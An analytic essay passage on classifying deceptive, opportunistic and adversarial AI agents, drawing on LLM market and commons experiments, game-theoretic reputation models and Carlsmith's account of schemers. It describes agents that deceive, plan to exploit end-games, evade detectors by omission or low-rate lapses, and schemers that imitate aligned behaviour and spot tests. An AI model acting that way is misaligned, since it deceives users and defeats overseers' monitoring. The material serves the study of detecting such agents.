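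True statements can deceive. Suppose a seller says that no customer has ever complained, without mentioning that there have been no customers. The seller believes the statement, so a test like MASK would find no lie, but the definition correctly counts this as deception because the seller is trying to create a false belief about the product.

Silence is harder to classify because the definition of deception requires "causing" a false belief. If an agent that usually reports hazards keeps quiet about one, its partner may infer that the way is clear, in which case the silence causes the false belief. If the partner already believed the way was clear, the silence only leaves that belief in place, and on a strict reading this is not deception. But the agent may have kept quiet for the same reason in both cases. MASK leaves out omissions.

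The definition also counts a bluff as deception even when the rules allow it. The weak defender deceives *T*, and a poker player who bets heavily on a bad hand deceives the other players. That is reasonable as a description of conduct, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the label to decide whom to punish. One could exempt moves that the target has agreed to expect, but the label would then depend on the rules of the game as well as on the agent.

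Finally, a prompt may tell a model to deceive. If an operator tells a model to pose as a doctor and call an untested pill safe, the model deceives the customer but not the operator, and much of the intention is the operator's. Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play and fiction from MASK, but they keep prompts that encourage a model to mislead a user or some other audience. To check that the resulting falsehoods were more than acting, they then asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6 percent of the cases they had classed as honest or lying.

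Prompts can also make a model more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 points. So for an agent run by a language model, "deceptive" describes the model and its prompt together.

### A market where deception can be counted

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, avoid most of these difficulties by recording the truth directly. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, trade in a simulated online market for ten rounds. For each product, a seller chooses the true quality and the advertised quality separately. Buyers see only the advertised quality, which also fixes the price, and learn the true quality after they have paid. The payoffs per product are:

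| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

The second row is an example of honesty without much value. A seller of openly shoddy goods tells the truth, but each sale creates only a quarter as much total gain as an honest sale of high-quality goods.

Sellers earn the most by deceiving buyers. A seller has $18 a round for production, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Selling nine low-quality products as high-quality earns $54, while selling four high-quality ones honestly earns $16. Buyers can rate sellers, but they can also afford everything on offer, and in practice they bought it all. Bad ratings therefore don't reduce a seller's income, and a seller that cared only about profit would deceive in every sale.

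The GPT-4o sellers deceived buyers in about 13 percent of sales, an average of 45.8 out of 357.0 per run. Their combined profit was $1,234, whereas constant deception would have earned $5,400. The reported totals for sellers and buyers match the payoff table if the remaining sales were about 216 honest high-quality ones and 95 honest low-quality ones, so the results are consistent with the stated rules.

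When Lei and colleagues questioned the sellers before they acted, every seller said it planned to exploit the end of the game, when reputation would no longer matter. An observer who relied on these stated plans would class all the sellers as opportunistic or deceptive, even though most of their individual sales were honest.

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a quality claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer who successfully challenged a false claim of high quality would receive the $8 deposit minus a $1 fee, leaving the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 out of 461.6, or 3 percent. The totals imply that no seller lost a deposit, since sellers and buyers ended up with exactly the amounts they would have had if no challenge had succeeded. The improvement must then have come from how sellers behaved once warrants existed, rather than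 from penalties they paid.

These results come from one model and five runs per condition, and the number of deceptive sales in the ratings-only market varied widely (a standard deviation of 21.5). The researchers told sellers to maximise profit and expressly allowed them to advertise any quality, so the false claims were closer to permitted bluffs than to broken rules. The rate also depended heavily on the setting, so it would be a mistake to treat 13 percent as GPT-4o's general level of dishonesty. In further runs, where sellers could exchange messages and received messages about financial pressure, deceptive sales in the ratings-only market averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run. That was about a fifth of the earlier figure, even though the pressure was supposed to encourage fraud.

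### Different kinds of deception behind one rate

Lei and colleagues count only one kind of deception, false claims about quality. In *The Structure of Deception*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, Shi (2026) argues that language-model agents deceive in several ways and that an overall lying rate hides the differences. Shi classifies deception by how far it serves a goal, what it misrepresents, and how it works. The mechanisms are fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which exploits how a listener will interpret a message.

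In the first of three experiments, nine language models played one-shot games in which players publicly announced a move and then chose what to do. Shi sorted broken promises by whether they benefited both the model and the group, only the model, only the group, or neither, and found that the models differed in which kinds they broke. For example, two models might each break 30 percent of their promises, one mainly when everybody gains and the other mainly at the group's expense. In most cases of deception, the model's written reasoning showed no sign that it was aware of deceiving anyone, which makes the deception harder to call intentional.

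The second experiment used repeated games in which agents planned privately before making a public announcement and a final choice. When an agent promises to cooperate and then defects, the other players can't tell whether it changed its mind or planned to defect when it made the promise, but the private plan shows which happened. Most of the deception in these games was planned before the promise. The private plan is useful evidence of intention, although it is still text that the model wrote because the experiment asked for it.

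In the third experiment, agents gathered resources, pursued goals set out in a story and talked freely, but did not have to announce anything. Shi compared their messages with a log of what they had discovered. Deception was more closely linked to how scarce resources were than to whether the agents' goals were aligned. When agents planned to deceive, they did so by withholding what they knew.

A monitor that marks each message true or false will miss omissions, because an omission leaves no message to mark. An agent could hide every discovery it made and still have a lying rate of zero. To catch an omission, the monitor would need a record of what the agent knew and a standard for what it should have shared. Shi reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that they concentrate on fabrication and cover omission and pragmatic distortion much less.

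## Opportunistic and adversarial agents

The labels "opportunistic" and "adversarial" describe an agent's aim, whereas "deceptive" describes its means. An opportunistic agent seeks its own gain and disregards any harm to others. An adversarial agent aims to cause harm and may give up gains of its own to do so. In SWARM's formulas, Aiersilan and Savitt have the opportunist maximise its immediate payoff *π* and ignore the externality *E*, while the adversary maximises the sum of *E* across the system.

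SWARM calculates *E* from the soft label *p*, so an agent that literally maximises *E* is trying to make its work look as harmful as possible, which is an odd goal for a saboteur. The scripted adversaries do roughly this, which makes them easy to spot. A competent saboteur would do real damage while keeping *p* high, and would be much harder to tell from an agent that is indifferent to harm.

### Self-interest with guile

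In 1975 the economist Oliver Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Luo's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems* (Utrecht University, 2018), starts from this definition. Guile means clever but usually dishonest methods, such as lying, withholding information or secretly shirking, so Williamson's opportunist is also deceptive. An example is a seller who advertises shoddy goods as good ones to make more money. SWARM's opportunist can act without guile, by openly cherry-picking tasks and leaving others to bear the harm.

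Luo writes a definition in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. If *s* is the situation before an action *a*, and do(*a*, *s*) the situation after it, then agent *i* acts opportunistically towards agent *j* when three conditions hold together:

Opportunism(*i*, *j*, *a*, *s*) = Knowasym(*i*, *j*, *φ*, *s*) ∧ Intend(*i*, *a*, pro(*i*), *s*) ∧ *φ*

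The statement *φ* is true if the action leaves *i* better off and *j* worse off, each judged by its own values. Knowasym, short for knowledge asymmetry, means that *i* knows *φ*, *j* does not, and *i* knows that *j* does not. The middle condition means that *i* acts to make itself better off. In Luo's example, a seller knows a cup has a crack in the bottom, while the buyer sees only that it looks good. Selling the cup meets all three conditions.

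Luo proves that an opportunist must know that *j* will lose but need not intend it. The proof uses a logic in which agents can foresee a consequence without intending it. For example, a patient going to the dentist expects pain but intends to have a tooth fixed, not to feel pain.

However, the formula doesn't exclude an agent that intends the loss. Suppose a seller with a grudge sells the cracked cup because he wants the buyer to be stuck with it. He counts the buyer's loss as a gain for himself, so he too acts to make himself better off and meets the same three conditions. Separating the two sellers would require a fourth condition, that *i* does not intend *j*'s loss, but no one could tell from the sale whether it held.

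Luo also extends the definition to sequences of actions, and shows that a sequence can be opportunistic even if no single step is. For example, a free rider in a large population can skip one small payment without anyone noticing the difference, but enough skipped payments leave everyone worse off. A monitor that judges interactions one at a time could miss this kind of opportunism.

For detection, Luo drops the conditions about knowledge and intention from the definition, because a monitor cannot observe mental states. The definition then requires only that one agent gains and another loses. The seller who wants money and the seller with the grudge both produce this outcome, and so does a seller who does not know that the cup is cracked.

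In *Eliminating Opportunism using an Epistemic Mechanism*, Luo, Knobbout and Meyer propose preventing opportunism by changing what agents know. They do not rely on identifying opportunists, because a system's designers may not know what each agent values, and so cannot tell which agents will be opportunistic. If the buyer learns about the crack, the seller can no longer exploit the buyer's ignorance, whether for money or out of spite.

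An experiment with language-model agents suggests that the opportunity matters. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier and a purchaser bargain over a price. The researchers vary only what the supplier privately knows and measure its share of the possible surplus. For example, if the goods cost 60 and the purchaser can pay at most 100, a price of 90 gives the supplier three quarters of the surplus. A supplier that knew the purchaser's maximum budget used it to anchor the negotiation and exploited the purchaser, while moderate information asymmetry could make the market fail.

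This is opportunism only in a broad sense. A buyer who pays 90 for something worth 100 is still better off than with no deal, so *φ* is false if "worse off" means worse than before the sale. It is true only if "worse off" means worse than at a fairer price, and people may disagree about what that price would be.

### Changing the incentives

Under SWARM's baseline payoffs, an opportunist and an adversary can behave identically until someone changes the incentives. In a simple example, an agent keeps half the surplus and chooses between careless and careful work. Careless work is beneficial with probability 0.5 and has no extra cost, while careful work is beneficial with probability 0.8 and costs the agent 0.5. The example assumes that the labels are accurate and leaves out reputation and transfers.

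| Work | *p* | Surplus | Expected harm | Payoff without a charge | Payoff if charged 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Without a charge, the opportunist works carelessly because it earns 0.05 more that way. This leaves its partner 0.45 worse off and adds 0.6 to the harm to others. The adversary also works carelessly, because careless work does more harm. An observer could not tell the two agents apart from these jobs, no matter how many it watched.

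With a 30 percent charge, careful work pays better, so the opportunist switches to it. The adversary doesn't care about its payoff and carries on as before. The charge therefore makes it possible to tell the two apart, but it also makes the opportunist look like an honest agent.

A charge above about 8 percent is enough to make the opportunist careful. Above 50 percent, even careful work loses money, and an opportunist that was free to leave would stop dealing. An honest agent with the same costs would also have to leave or work at a loss.

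Many agents may fall between these pure types. Suppose an agent adds *λE* to its payoff, where *λ* is the value it puts on each unit of harm. The opportunist has *λ* = 0, a spiteful agent has a positive *λ*, and an agent that minds hurting others has a negative one. If *ρ* is the share of the harm that the agent is charged for, it will be careless whenever

*λ* > *ρ* − 0.083

At a charge of 30 percent, an agent remains careless only if the value it places on each unit of harm, *λ*, is more than about 0.22. Raising the charge in steps until the agent stops being careless would therefore give an estimate of *λ*. "Opportunistic" and "adversarial" would then be ranges of *λ* with no natural border between them.

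The estimate depends on knowing how much careful work costs the agent. At a 30 percent charge, careful work is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.63. A purely self-interested agent with a higher cost, perhaps because it isn't very capable, will stay careless and look like an adversary.

The test also needs agents that respond to incentives. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that theirs mostly do not, because the scripts treat taxes, suspensions and audits as accounting penalties. A charge lowers the scripted opportunist's income without changing its work, even though they describe the agent as a payoff maximiser. Agents run by language models sometimes do respond. In a study by Lei and colleagues, GPT-4o sellers deceived buyers much less often once warrants were available.

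### Six uncooperative strategies

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, studied what happens when one agent in a group of language-model agents pursues its own gain at the others' expense. They took six strategies from game theory and related fields:

| Strategy | What the agent does | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share, often while sounding polite | The tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource |
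| Strategic deception | Makes promises it plans to break | Cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody |
| Threat | Uses threats to make others give up resources | Brinkmanship |
| Punishment | Harms those who break rules or compete with it, even at a cost to itself | Spite |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early, so that others have to accept worse terms | Stackelberg competition, in which one firm moves before its rivals |
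| Panic buying | Overuses the resource early because it fears that others will | Research on fear and greed in groups |

The experiments use GovSim, a simulation in which four agents discuss how to use a shared resource and then each decide how much to take. The resource is a fishery, a sheep pasture or a pollution quota. In the researchers' fishery example, the stock is 100 fish and the group can safely catch 40 a month. The stock lasts if all four agents take 10 each, but if one secretly takes 25, the group exceeds the safe catch by 15 a month and the fishery collapses in month seven.

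Before each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes five plans for the uncooperative agent, each covering all 12 rounds. It discards any that break the rules or don't fit the strategy, and scores the rest on how well they fit, how much they would gain, how hard they would be to detect and how persuasive their messages are. It then revises the best plan after every round. On a "system health" score that combines five measures and is 100 for a fully cooperative group, the fishery fell to 51.1 with a single unchecked plan and to 16.1 with the full procedure.

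The next table shows the main results, averaged over the six strategies. Overuse is the percentage of extraction decisions that exceeded the sustainable limit.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 34.4 |
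| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 76.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 | 80.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise these results as perfect stability when all agents cooperate, and collapse within 1 to 7 rounds with overuse of 17 to 80 percent when one does not. Only the two GPT models were perfectly stable when all agents cooperated. Mistral 7B ruined the resource in the first round with or without an uncooperative agent, so its collapse is no evidence about the effect of such an agent. The strongest groups did not always collapse, since GPT-5-mini's lasted all 12 rounds in a fifth of runs despite an uncooperative member.

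Only the threat strategy provides evidence that the damage extends beyond the fishery. It cut system health from 100 to 20 in the fishery, from 96.1 to 14.5 in the pasture, and from 89.9 to 13.3 in the pollution environment.

### What the detectors missed

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) released a first version of the study in November, with the same list of strategies but no detection experiments. For the 2026 version, they gave GPT-5.1-mini the task description and a transcript, and asked it to name the uncooperative agent or answer "None". They tried two prompts, and the one that simply asked whether any agent was acting uncooperatively worked better than the one that listed 12 psychological warning signs, such as manipulation, flattery and lack of remorse.

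The detectors readily caught threats and greedy exploitation, but largely missed strategic deception and panic buying. Their success on two of the six strategies is limited evidence of their ability, because the agents they caught were announcing what they were doing. The threatening agent's prompt instructs it to declare that it will take 25 units every month and will empty the resource if anyone objects. The greedy agent's prompt instructs it to "be openly selfish", although the strategy's definition includes hiding greed behind cooperative language. One greedy plan opens with a message about going "all in from the start", yet it received full marks for being hard to detect.

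The only way to expose an agent that promises to take 10 fish but takes 25 is to compare its words with its catch. Panic buying may also be hard to identify, because an anxious agent can sound genuinely concerned about the fish stock.

Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the detector named Luke, who was always the uncooperative agent. Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not report how often it accused someone in a fully cooperative group. A detector that answered "Luke" every time would score 100 percent, so the results cannot show how useful either prompt would be in a system where most agents are cooperative.

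The reported 96.7 percent accuracy is the share of transcripts in which annotators found the intended strategy. Three annotators divided up 30 fishery transcripts, five for each strategy, and found the intended strategy in 29. (The main text lists the one failure under panic buying, but the detailed results list it under strategic deception.) This shows that the agents mostly followed their instructions, but not that an observer could have identified the strategy without being told it.

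### Agents or episodes

The six strategies are better understood as labels for how an agent behaves at a given time than as types of agent. In the comparison of strategies, GPT-4.1-mini played the cooperative agents and all six strategies, and the prompt determined which. Behavior also changes within a run. A panic buyer may cooperate until the stock falls below a set level. In a sample punishment plan, the agent takes between 6 and 8 units a round until another agent takes 15, then takes 40 in every remaining round.

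That plan closely resembles FRIEDMAN, the unforgiving program in Axelrod's tournament. Axelrod classed FRIEDMAN as "nice", but Kulshreshtha and colleagues class the same pattern as uncooperative. Their punisher is harsher in one way. Its limit is 8 units, below the sustainable share of 10 in the fishery illustration, so it could punish agents that were doing no harm.

A single episode can also fit more than one label. The greedy agent in the illustration says it agrees to take 10 fish but secretly takes 25, which is also strategic deception. Greedy and threatening agents may both take 25 a month and differ only in what they say about it.

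The labels also don't settle whether an agent is opportunistic or adversarial. Kulshreshtha and colleagues present all six strategies as ways to maximise individual gain, but they also prompt the greedy agent to deplete the area as quickly as possible. These goals can conflict. Taking 10 fish a month for 12 months yields 120, so an agent that takes 25 a month does better only if the fishery survives for at least five months. Greedy and first-mover agents caused the fastest collapses, which limited what they could collect. If a fishery collapses in its second month, the agent responsible may be an opportunist that failed to plan beyond its next catch or an adversary that intended the collapse.

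## When different types behave alike

The fishery that collapses in its second month is not the only case so far in which two kinds of agent leave the same record. Rational and altruistic BAR nodes can do so too, as can an honest agent and one that is still earning trust in order to abuse it. An observer might hope that a longer record would settle such cases, but a short argument explains why it may not:

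1. An observer has to infer an agent's type from observables.
2. Some types produce the same observables, with the same probabilities, in every situation the observer has seen.
3. So no amount of further data from those situations can tell these types apart.

Types that coincide in this way are observationally equivalent. The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule, which says how an observation should change the odds between two types:

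odds after = odds before × P(observation | type A) / P(observation | type B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For observationally equivalent types it is always 1, so an observer who starts with odds of 3 to 1 that an agent is honest rather than deceptive will still have the same odds after a million interactions.

The argument is valid but narrow, and there are three ways around it, each with drawbacks. First, it covers only the situations the observer has seen, and a new kind of situation may separate the types at once. Second, it assumes that the observer has only observables, whereas someone who can read the agent's code, or who knows how its developers built it, has other evidence. Third, types that behave almost alike can still be separated, although this may take a long time.

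### Four strategies and a test

The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a clear example, with four strategies that all open by cooperating. Two of them, TIT FOR TAT and grim trigger (the unforgiving rule that FRIEDMAN followed), appeared in Axelrod's tournament. The third, always-cooperate, never defects. The fourth, win-stay-lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

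Against an opponent that always cooperates, all four cooperate in every round, so nobody can tell them apart.

Now suppose the observer is the other player and runs a test. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, she defects in round 11 and cooperates in rounds 12 and 13. If her partner is still defecting in round 13, she defects again in round 14 and cooperates in round 15. After the test, she cooperates for the rest of the 200-round game, except against grim trigger, where she defects because that is then her best reply. The table shows her partner's moves (C for cooperate, D for defect), and the last column compares her total for the game with what she would have earned by cooperating throughout.

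| Partner | Round 11 | Round 12 | Round 13 | Round 14 | Round 15 | Effect on her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | +2 |
| TIT FOR TAT | C | D | C | C | C | −1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | D | C | −6 |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D | −379 |

Her first defection identifies always-cooperate by round 12 and TIT FOR TAT by round 13. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift still look the same, because win-stay-lose-shift keeps defecting as long as defecting earns it 5 points. Her second defection cuts that payoff to 1, so win-stay-lose-shift goes back to cooperating, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

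Testing for grim trigger therefore ends cooperation with it, and she loses 379 of the 600 points she would otherwise have earned. A player who intends to keep cooperating gains nothing from the test, since she would earn 3 points a round from any of the four. But a player willing to exploit an always-cooperate partner for the rest of the game raises her total by 378 points if she finds one, so the test is worthwhile for her if always-cooperate is somewhat more likely than grim trigger.

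Albrecht and Stone discuss this trade-off in their survey. An observer can learn about an agent by making an occasional random move, but this doesn't account for the risk that the move will influence the agent in unintended ways. Some of the methods they describe instead choose each move by estimating what it would reveal about the agent's type and how this would affect the rest of the interaction. Such a method would avoid testing an agent that is likely to be a grim trigger, so it would never find out whether the agent was one.

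### Types that differ a little

Exact equivalence is a limiting case. Suppose that honest agents produce bad outcomes in 5 percent of interactions and deceivers in 10 percent. Each bad outcome doubles the odds that an agent is a deceiver, and each good one multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the agent really is a deceiver, the natural logarithm of the odds rises with each interaction by an average of

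0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

Reaching 20-to-1 evidence against the agent requires a total rise of ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 145 interactions on average. A SWARM run has 300 steps, with one proposal at each. If the five agents in the baseline population proposed equally often, each would make only 60 proposals, so an observer who judged agents by their proposals would usually run out of data before reaching 20 to 1.

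Even this evidence may not justify a confident verdict. If one agent in 20 is a deceiver, the odds that a given agent is one start at 1 to 19, and evidence of 20 to 1 raises them only to 20 to 19, or about 51 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 285 interactions. A deceiver can also slow detection while giving up little. If it produces bad outcomes in 6 percent of interactions instead of 10, evidence of 20 to 1 takes about 3,000 interactions.

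A deceiver that matches the honest error rate until it strikes gives no evidence of deception beforehand. One that makes no errors at all may look even more honest. After 145 clean interactions, an observer choosing between the two original types, honest agents and sloppy deceivers, would favour honesty by about 2,500 to 1, because honest agents produce clean results more often.

As in the earlier example of TIT FOR TAT and JOSS, the true type is missing from the observer's list. Even an honest agent would have only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of producing 145 clean interactions in a row. An observer who checked whether either type fitted the record well, and not only which fitted better, would suspect that the list was incomplete. If the list included a flawless deceiver, 59 clean interactions would be enough to give 20 to 1 evidence for that type over the ordinary honest one. But an unusually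 careful honest agent would leave the same clean record, so adding that type too would bring back the original problem of telling apart types that behave alike.

### Why bad types imitate good ones

Types can coincide by accident, but agents often have a reason to make their behaviour match. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a monopolist that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each of several markets. Each rival sees what happened in earlier markets and decides whether to enter its own. If it enters, the monopolist either gives way or fights, for example by cutting its prices sharply. The payoffs in each market are as follows, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

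| What happens | Rival | Weak monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Rival enters, monopolist gives way | *b* | 0 |
| Rival enters, monopolist fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

A "strong" monopolist, by contrast, prefers fighting to giving way. It gets 0 if it fights and −1 if it gives way.

The economist Reinhard Selten had pointed out that a weak monopolist can't scare off later rivals by fighting early ones if everyone knows it is weak. In the last market it has no later rivals to deter, so it will give way. Fighting in the second-to-last market would therefore not deter the last rival, so it will give way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so every rival enters and the monopolist never fights.

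Kreps and Wilson show that a small doubt about the monopolist's type changes this. In the equilibrium they describe, a rival stays out if *p*, the probability it assigns to the monopolist being strong, is greater than *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of markets left, including the rival's own. If *b* is 1/2 and *p* starts at 1/10, every rival stays out until only three markets are left, because 1/10 is more than (1/2)⁴ but less than (1/2)³.

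The rival in the third-to-last market enters. A weak monopolist then fights with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4. A fight raises *p*, the probability that the monopolist is strong, to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the next rival also enters, a weak monopolist again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises *p* to 0.5. The two types are certain to respond differently to entry only in the last market, where a weak monopolist gives way to any rival that enters.

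A much smaller doubt is enough in a longer game. With the same *b*, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong keeps every rival out while more than ten markets remain. The monopolist never has to fight, so the rivals learn nothing about its type. They are too afraid of a strong monopolist to enter a market, which could expose a weak one, much as fear of grim trigger would stop a cautious player from defecting.

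Players can also imitate cooperative types. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1996), a set of lecture notes, summarises a companion model of 1982 by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson. In that model a few players can play only TIT FOR TAT, and many others pretend to be one of them. The few have little direct influence and matter because others imitate them. A researcher who counted honest agents in such a population by their conduct could overestimate their number many times over.

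Imitating another type is worthwhile only if the agent can benefit from it later. A monopolist that values each later market at less than 1/(*a* + 1) times the one before will give way the first time a rival enters. Even a patient monopolist has less reason to pretend as the end approaches. This fits the behavior planned by the GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' market, whose stated plans all included exploiting the last rounds.

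The outcome also changes when the rival testing the monopolist may itself be strong, meaning that it profits from entering even if the monopolist fights. Kreps and Wilson examine this case in a second model, in which a single rival faces the monopolist repeatedly. A weak rival may now enter in order to look strong. Both sides keep accepting losses to keep up appearances, but a weak player eventually gives in.

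However, an agent may keep imitating another type even when others privately know its real type. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a weak monopolist may keep fighting even if every rival knows it is weak, as long as the rivals are unsure whether the others know.

### When imitation wears off

In the monopolist's game, rivals see every move, but observers of real agents often see only noisy results. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under certain conditions this noise eventually exposes the imitator, even though it might seem to make imitation easier.

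They consider one long-lived player who meets a new short-lived player in every round. One of their examples translates naturally into a contractor and a series of customers, with the contractor's payoff first:

| | Customer trusts | Customer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Shoddy work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Customers cannot see how the contractor worked. They see a public signal, such as a good or bad review, which is more often good after honest work. The contractor may be a "commitment type" that always works honestly, or a "normal type" that maximises its own payoff over time. The theorem states that if the contractor is normal, then in any Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) the probability that customers assign to the commitment type falls to zero in the long run. It rests on three assumptions:

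- Every signal can follow every action, so no single review proves anything.
- Different actions produce signals with sufficiently different frequencies that customers with enough data could identify any fixed action.
- Customers have a single best reply to the commitment type's action, and against that reply the normal type would rather act differently. In the example, customers do best to trust an honest contractor, but a contractor that has their trust earns 3 from shoddy work and only 2 from honest work.

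The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that customers remained unsure of the contractor's type forever. The signals would have to look the same under both types, since otherwise customers would keep learning from them. Customers would therefore expect honest work from either type and trust the contractor. But once their beliefs had settled, another bad review would hardly change them, so a normal contractor could do a shoddy job with almost no harm to its reputation. It would do so repeatedly, and the signals would then differ between the two types. Cripps and colleagues thus attribute the exposure to many small lapses, each of which seems harmless to the contractor.

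With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last. Customers would notice the first shoddy job and stop trusting the contractor, so a patient normal type may never risk one. Customers would then never learn the contractor's type, but they would get honest work for as long as the threat of losing their trust held. If they care only about the quality of the work, not knowing the contractor's type does them no harm in this case.

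Perfect monitoring doesn't protect the imitator if the honest type lapses at random. If the honest type did honest work only three quarters of the time, one shoddy job would no longer prove that a contractor was normal, and the theorem would apply again. This case may be closer to real agents, since honest ones make mistakes too.

The theorem gives no date for the exposure. Cripps and colleagues compare it with an earlier result by Fudenberg and Levine, which showed that a sufficiently patient normal type can earn nearly as much as if it could commit to honest work. In the contractor example, the normal type imitates the honest one for a long time before customers find out, so an observer with a short record cannot infer much from the fact that imitation must eventually fail. Reputations may also last indefinitely if the contractor's type can change, for instance when a business gets a new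 owner, because the possibility of change keeps renewing customers' uncertainty.

Each assumption also excludes some agents from the theorem. An agent that can fake good signals, as SWARM's faking agent does, may break the assumption about frequencies. The temptation in the model is also the same in every round, one extra point for shoddy work. An agent waiting for a single large opportunity may have no reason to commit small lapses in the meantime, so the evidence that gradually exposes the contractor may not build up.

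### Predicting an opponent that predicts back

Both reputation models assume that the players are already in equilibrium, where each correctly anticipates what every type will do. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) ask whether players could learn to anticipate this by watching one another.

The main example is matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins a prize if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. The prizes are things like ice cream and milk shakes, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values them. Suppose B's past moves lead A to predict tails, so A plays tails. If B is a good predictor, she will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. The same happens with any prediction that leads a player to choose one side for certain.

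For both predictions to be right, at least one player must choose at random, and a rational player does so only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. In Foster and Young's example, if B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B's values for four different prizes must satisfy one exact equation for her payoffs to be equal. Only finitely many predictions are possible at any point, because each depends on a finite history of moves. If the players' values are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. So at least one player predicts badly in every round.

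This simple version assumes that players think only about the current round. The full theorem allows them to care about the future and to use any method of learning from observed actions. It covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires each player to randomize over all of their actions. After small, private, random changes to the payoffs, at least one player's predictions never become reliably accurate. In the published version, Foster and Young state that predicted probabilities differ substantially from the true ones for a positive fraction of the time.

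The result applies only to players in the game. An outside observer may notice that each player shows heads about half the time and accurately predict the long-run average. But a monitor that decides whom to inspect is a player. If it wants to inspect exactly when an agent cheats, and the agent wants to cheat exactly when nobody inspects, their interests resemble those in matching pennies. The theorem does not extend to every interaction. Two agents that both gain from cooperating, for example, may have good reason to become predictable.

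Foster and Young contrast their theorem with a more hopeful one by Kalai and Lehrer, which Albrecht and Stone also describe. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who assign probabilities to possible strategies and update them by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if they initially give any positive probability to the strategies actually in play. Economists call this condition a "grain of truth".

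In matching pennies, a player's list of possible strategies can look complete and still omit the opponent's true strategy. Suppose that each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias, with a list that includes every possible bias. A player who holds such a belief almost always has a definite best reply, and so will play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither player is tossing a coin, so neither list contains the other's true strategy. The lists are wrong because the players use them to choose their moves.

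An incomplete list does less damage when the other agent has no reason to be unpredictable. Albrecht and Stone cite an experiment in a grid-world game called "pursuit", where a program performed well without the true types on its list, as long as the list included sufficiently similar ones. They also report that an observer's initial probabilities can have a lasting effect on its payoffs. This is unavoidable for observationally equivalent types, because no observation can change the starting odds between them.

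### AI systems with different motives

The same difficulty arises for AI systems whose developers can observe what they do in training but not why. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes four classes of system by motive. Suppose, extending one of his examples, that training rewards a system for collecting gold coins:

| Class | What the system wants | Why it collects coins in training |
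|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins, the goal that training specifies | It wants the coins |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Something that usually goes with coins, such as shiny objects | The coins are shiny |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Power later, for itself or for other AIs | Good performance in training helps it gain power |

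An "episode" is roughly the period over which training pushes a system to do well. The last two classes, reward seekers and schemers, both understand how training works and aim for reward, which Carlsmith calls playing the training game. Reward seekers want the reward for its own sake, while schemers want it as a means to something else. All four classes may collect coins equally well, in which case the number of coins collected doesn't show which class a system belongs to.

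New situations can separate some of the classes. A room with shiny objects and no coins might reveal the second class, and a way to get reward without collecting coins might reveal the third. The schemer is harder to expose because it imitates deliberately. If it recognises either situation as a test, it can choose whatever response it thinks the testers want. A real chance to seize power would be more informative, but nobody can safely offer one as a test. In the prisoner's dilemma, the tester loses 379 points by running the decisive test, whereas here the testers might lose control of the system.

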